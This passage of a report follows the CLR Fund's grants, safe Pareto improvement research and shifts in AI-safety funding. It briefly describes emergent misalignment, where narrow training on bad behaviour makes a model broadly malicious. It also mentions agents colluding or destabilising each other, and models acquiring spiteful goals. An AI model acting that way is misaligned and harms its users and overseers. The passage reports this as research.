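The two countries can agree to play on paper first. They commit in advance to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each possible pair of answers. Each then secretly writes "navy" or "announce", and they reveal their answers together. Some of the lotteries give one country the whole passage, which neither would normally try to take for fear of international outrage. The lotteries turn a payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2.

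| What the countries choose | Usual payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 version gives −5.5 for the last case, but their formula requires −4, which an even chance of war or joint control would produce. The formula doesn't change either country's incentives, so a country that would have sent its navy should write "navy". Two countries that would certainly have fought now fight only half the time, and neither is worse off in any outcome.

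The scheme works only if the countries can make binding commitments, will play two games with the same structure in the same way, and agree on which improvement to adopt. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tested variants on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Payments between the players made improvements available much more often but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

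The idea of safe Pareto improvements predates the fund's support. Oesterheld proposed an early form of it, the surrogate goal, in unpublished work at CLR two years before the fund existed. He and Vincent Conitzer presented the idea at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, the year before his first grant.

The fund did help people who developed the idea. Anthony DiGiovanni received $83,343 over three semesters of a doctorate in statistics at Michigan and later joined CLR. He wrote *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) with Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé. The paper is about players who act through programs that can respond to each other's code. If the programs' usual choices would lead to a bad outcome for both players, the programs "renegotiate" and switch to a better one. DiGiovanni published CLR's research agenda on the subject in April 2026.

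Nathaniel Sauerberg received $15,277 in September 2023 so that he could research safe Pareto improvements that use cryptographic commitments instead of teaching. His paper with Oesterheld on the sea passage fits that description well, since it studies promises that outsiders can check and suggests using cryptography to run the lotteries fairly. The final version, dated March 2026, appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. By then Sauerberg was a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. Oesterheld was still working on the topic that November, at Carnegie Mellon University.

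In the 2025 version of their paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld could name only two other published works on safe Pareto improvements: Oesterheld and Conitzer's original paper and the one by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. All three had an author whom the fund supported at some point. That is a good return for a handful of grants, but hardly anyone outside this group had taken up the subject. Within CLR, safe Pareto improvements are now one of two lines of research, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Updates*.

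### Grants, workshops and fellowships

Niels Warncke now leads the other line of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), on the personalities that AI models acquire in training. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR staff contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general. They also led work on "inoculation prompting", a simple way to prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work on emergent misalignment. Warncke's £3,200 grant probably played little part in this, because he later had a CLR fellowship and then a job there.

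The fund's effect is hard to separate from that of CLR's fellowships. CLR received 67 applications for its first summer programme, in 2020, and made 11 offers. It reported that the programme led directly to at least four hires and two grants. The next year it hired three more fellows. DiGiovanni had won a place as a fellow before his first grant, and the managers cited his application as a reason to fund him. Sauerberg was also a CLR fellow. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), he also visited Carnegie Mellon's cooperative AI laboratory and took part in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Any of these might have led him to the same paper.

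CLR's workshops also led to research that no grant funded. EAF held three in 2019, in Berlin, the San Francisco Bay Area and near London. Conversations at one inspired Adrian Hutter, who worked at Google in Zurich, to write a paper on how players learn when they can see each other's strategies.

Jaime Sevilla's grant is a clearer case, because he applied through the open round and spent the money outside CLR. The £10,000 supported six months as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *My experience as a CLR grantee and visiting researcher*, he wrote that the visit had "helped cement" his research agenda, which had come to focus on forecasting and the effects of new technologies. While there, he applied for about five jobs and ten graduate programmes, and he won funding for a doctorate at Aberdeen. He later co-founded Epoch AI, which studies trends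 in AI. The fund's managers had doubted that his project would produce much and expected him to work on s-risks only occasionally. The small grant may have helped AI research more than it helped the fund's own cause. But he was applying so widely that he might soon have found another route into research without it.

The effect of teaching buy-outs is clearer, at least on grantees' time. Without the money, Ahmed and Kokotajlo would have spent many more hours teaching. DiGiovanni estimated that his first grant, which worked in much the same way, would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks. The grant was $36,081, including tuition, so each hour cost about $160. The managers also made the grant because they expected the teaching job to be much worse for his career.

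Some of the fund's other grantees had good alternatives. Treutlein had offers from several competitive master's and doctoral programmes, and doctoral students often receive funding from their universities. Oesterheld was already in the field, in the fourth year of a doctorate, and his grant paid for extra time and travel. By contrast, the managers thought it unlikely that anyone else would have paid for the fund's first project, a 2018 survey of effective altruists' views on population ethics.

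The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has made only modest claims about what the grants achieved. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* says they seemed to have led to "some meaningful publications and activities", as far as staff could already tell. The list of grants doesn't show how much the money mattered, because it leaves out rejected applicants. If those who only just missed out went on to similar careers, the grants probably made little difference. Even that comparison would be rough, since the fund's managers were trying to pick the people most likely to succeed anyway.

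## Larger funders arrive and the fund shrinks, 2021 to 2026

By the end of 2020 the CLR Fund had awarded thirteen grants worth about $630,000, counting money it later added to some of them. In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced that the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, had committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). This was more than twenty times the total of the CLR Fund's grants. CAIF pays for research on how AI systems, and the people using them, can cooperate and avoid destructive conflict.

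That September the same donor committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Polaris Ventures*. The money helped set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under Vincent Conitzer, who had introduced safe Pareto improvements with Caspar Oesterheld. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) added $500,000, its first major grant. The foundation's *Announcements* describes the lab's goal as a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents.

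The CLR Fund had made this kind of research a high priority in 2018, but it could not have paid for a university laboratory. The $3.5 million is more than twice what the fund has given away in total.

### From FTX tokens to Macroscopic Ventures

The Center for Emerging Risk Research started in 2019. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and Macroscopic Ventures in early 2025. Ruairi Donnelly, one of its founders, was chief of staff at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

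Some of the charity's early money came from FTX's own digital token, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarizes a *WSJ Pro Bankruptcy* report. FTX let early employees buy the token for 5 cents a few weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary in tokens and had FTX send them to the charity as a grant. The grant was about 11.2 million tokens, worth about $11.2 million at the opening price. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

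Its assets then rose from about $45 million in late 2020 to about $550 million in September 2021 and fell to about $200 million in July 2022, according to successive versions of the EA Forum's entry. Most of the $550 million was in assets it could not easily sell.

The new donor was close to the people who ran the CLR Fund. Donnelly chaired the trustees of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) from July 2021, when it registered as a British charity, until July 2023. Jonas Vollmer, one of the fund's first managers, sat on the same board. CLR advised the donor on its grants, and CLR's staff advised on the founding of CAIF and helped administer it at the start, according to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022).

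These ties have lasted. Jesse Clifton, who led CLR until around the start of 2025, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. He joined CAIF's board on 6 June 2025, the day Donnelly left it.

The $15 million is therefore weak evidence that CLR had won over outsiders, since the donor already shared CLR's interests. CAIF's first board is better evidence. Besides Donnelly, it included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic; Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics; and Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind. They lent their names to the goal of making AI systems cooperate better, though they could support it without accepting any claims about s-risks.

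Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. At that rate, it gives away the equivalent of the CLR Fund's lifetime total roughly every three weeks. It also invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B rounds. In its Idealist profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, it reports making up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined and expects to deploy much more.

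Its interests overlap heavily with CLR's and include conflict between AI systems, the welfare of AI systems, and misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people. David Althaus, co-author of CLR's 2016 essay on s-risks, and Tobias Baumann, now one of the fund's managers, wrote about malevolent people in 2020. This funder can support much of the work the CLR Fund was set up to support, with far larger sums.

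### What CAIF does with the money

The Cooperative AI Foundation spent £1.73 million in 2024, more than the CLR Fund has granted in eight years. According to the foundation's *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2024), most of its income that year was a $3.0 million instalment of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment from Macroscopic. That commitment may be part of the original $15 million.

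A committee that includes outside advisers assesses applications to CAIF. CAIF's trustees make the final decision on grants above £50,000, and its executives decide on smaller ones. This gives CAIF more outside scrutiny than the CLR Fund, where two of the three managers are also CLR trustees.

CAIF is also very selective. In 2024 it received just over 350 applications for research grants and funded three, for a total of £657,000, with two more awaiting revisions. The three grants averaged £219,000, while the CLR Fund's average grant is about $36,000. CAIF's arrival probably did not help someone who needed £5,000 for a summer of research, though CAIF has since added an early-career track.

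CAIF did more for students than the CLR Fund, which has made only 12 study grants since 2018. CAIF accepted 16 of the 150 applicants to its first doctoral fellowship, eight of them with full funding. It also ran a summer school for 46 people and a contest in which 197 participants built language model agents that had to cooperate in text-based worlds.

In summer 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) invited applications to a $10 million fund with much bigger partners: Google DeepMind, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA). Google.org also supported the fund. CAIF's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that making each AI model safe is not enough once many people's agents interact on the same digital infrastructure. These agents might collude, fight or destabilise one another in ways that no test of a single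 model would reveal.

The partners offered grants of up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years of work. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. The partners cited many earlier works as foundations, including papers by Clifton and by Conitzer and Oesterheld.

People can support this programme without holding suffering-focused ethics. It is the sort of shared objective that Open Philanthropy had encouraged with its 2019 grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). But a researcher studying which conflicts between AI systems would cause the most suffering, or whether preventing some of them might backfire, would probably still need a more specialised funder.

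### Forty-six grants, with most of the money before 2022

The CLR Fund could have become that specialised funder, but its spending fell after 2021 and had almost stopped by 2025, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's public list of grants shows.

| Year of first payment | Grants | Listed in dollars | Listed in pounds | Rough total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,450 | – | $53,000 |
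| 2019 | 6 | $223,247 | – | $223,000 |
| 2020 | 5 | $353,942 | – | $354,000 |
| 2021 | 7 | $530,819 | – | $531,000 |
| 2022 | 8 | $97,044 | £78,720 | $197,000 |
| 2023 | 5 | $62,788 | £29,000 | $100,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $63,911 | £81,735 | $170,000 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 | – | $1,300 |
| 2026 | 2 | $5,000 | £1,200 | $6,500 |

The rough totals use a rate of $1.27 to the pound, and the 2024 total includes a grant of €2,500. The 46 grants come to $1,391,501, £190,655 and €2,500, or about $1.6 million. EAF had hoped to give away up to $1.5 million in the first year.

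The 20 grants from 2018 to 2021 account for $1.16 million, about 70 per cent of the total. One grant to the University of Michigan made up nearly half of the money for 2021. Without it, the peak would have come in 2020 and the decline would look more gradual. The table counts renewals under the year of the first payment, which slightly overstates the totals for the early years. CLR's accounts give somewhat higher sums for 2023 and 2024, about $121,000 and $176,000 at the same exchange rate, but the trend is the same.

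The drop after 2024 is much sharper. Since January 2025 the fund has made three grants totaling less than $8,000. They paid for research on emergent misalignment, on the conditions for particular harmful scenarios, and on how advanced AI agents might influence each other without causal contact.

The fund still had money at the end of 2024, when CLR held £127,507 that it could spend only on the fund's grants, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). That is about twenty times what the fund has paid out since. The balance had barely changed in a year, although CLR paid out £128,874 in grants, so about as much must have come in. Some of it may have come from EAF, which was winding up and handing over donations.

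CLR's trustees wrote that they planned to continue evaluating grants in 2025. They signed their report that October, eight days after the fund's only payment of the year, and gave no reason for the decline in grants. The fund had not run out of money. The trustees said CLR had cut back its work on building a research community because of new leadership, changes of strategy and the end of temporary contracts. These changes could easily have left less time for grants too. Promising applicants may also have found money elsewhere, or the managers may have raised their standards.

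### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the main alternative for longtermist donors when the CLR Fund began, has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds. That is about 18 times as many grants as the CLR Fund has made, and 21 times as much money.

The average grant was similar, at about $43,000 against $36,000, and the two funds made similar kinds of grant. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) includes $60,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment and $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science. The LTFF was larger mainly because it found many more people to support, which is easier for a fund with a wide remit.

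The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in August 2026 that it would close. Its lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers wanted to move on. He said that few others were making AI safety grants when the LTFF started, but that several funders now make many of them and staff at AI companies have billions of dollars to give away. He thought the field needed people who could spot neglected ideas more than it needed more hours of evaluation. He also thought that full-time grantmakers tend to lose touch with the work they fund.

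He also described friction with the LTFF's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants that excited him most went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the Centre to legal and reputational risk, and he had begun to consider that when choosing grants. The managers did not want a new team to inherit the LTFF's name because they thought its reputation depended on particular people's judgement.

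About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside three-quarters of it for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and planned to distribute much of that share through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to rely on and how heavily. This could suit a minority cause such as s-risks, since one sympathetic evaluator and one donor who trusts that evaluator may be enough to fund a project. A reader warned that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The CLR Fund had faced the same problem with its grants to former staff.

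The remaining quarter went to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Its main purpose is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe from AI through technical research and governance. In *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds also invites applications on "flourishing futures" and digital sentience, but it expects these areas to receive a minority of grants because it anticipates few applications. EA Funds doesn't mention s-risks in either of its descriptions of the fund.

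Even so, the new fund could pay for a good deal of s-risk research. Work on emergent misalignment or on conflict between AI systems fits its main purpose, whatever the researcher's reasons. A study of how people view digital minds, like the doctoral research the CLR Fund supported in 2024, could fit under digital sentience. The CLR Fund's 2022 grant for research on long-term wild animal suffering would probably fall outside the new fund's scope.

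Grant size could be another obstacle. The Transformative AI Fund usually gives $10,000 to $150,000, and the CLR Fund's last three grants were all under $10,000. EA Funds argues that early-stage projects often need small sums that large institutions find impractical to give. If that is right, a fund willing to pay £1,200 for a piece of research is still useful. The Transformative AI Fund has promised its first public report on its grants before the end of 2026, which should show more clearly how broad its interests are.

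### Who pays for CLR

CLR itself has much more money than its fund. It spent about £2.36 million in 2024, and the fund's grants made up 5 to 6 per cent of that. The institutional donors CLR lists include Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Community Foundation Ireland and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

Much of CLR's income has come from related parties, meaning people or organisations with close ties to those who run the charity. They provided £2.73 million of its £3.38 million in the 18 months to the end of 2022. In 2023 they provided £1.63 million of £3.04 million, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023). CLR did not name them. Polaris was probably one, since CLR's chairman had co-founded it, and EAF may have been another. Ordinary donations paid directly to CLR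 came to only £8,904 in 2023, though some donors gave through EAF.

Relying on so few donors was risky. On 8 December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Stefan Torges appealed for at least $750,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) warned of a short-term shortfall and "a lot of medium-term funding uncertainty". CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. The timing suggests a link with the collapse of FTX, where Polaris had money in a frozen account.

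The crisis did not last, and CLR ended 2023 with a surplus of just over £1 million. Its income fell to £2.31 million in 2024, slightly less than it spent, but it still had £2.5 million in unrestricted reserves at the end of the year.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has since also funded research at CLR. It awarded £74,344 for a project there by Mia Taylor, running from 2025 to 2026, on whether the examples in a model's training data make it more likely to acquire goals such as spite. The grant is about twelve times what the CLR Fund has paid out since the start of 2025. Some of the money presumably came from Macroscopic, which also supports CLR directly, so CAIF's support adds less to CLR's financial independence than a grant from an unrelated donor would.

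Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, has a page on the fund. *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund* describes it as supporting "promising projects and individuals". The listing makes the fund easier for individual donors to find, but it is much weaker evidence of quality than a review of past grants would be. Donors can give to CLR's own work through its website, but they now have to email CLR to give to the fund.
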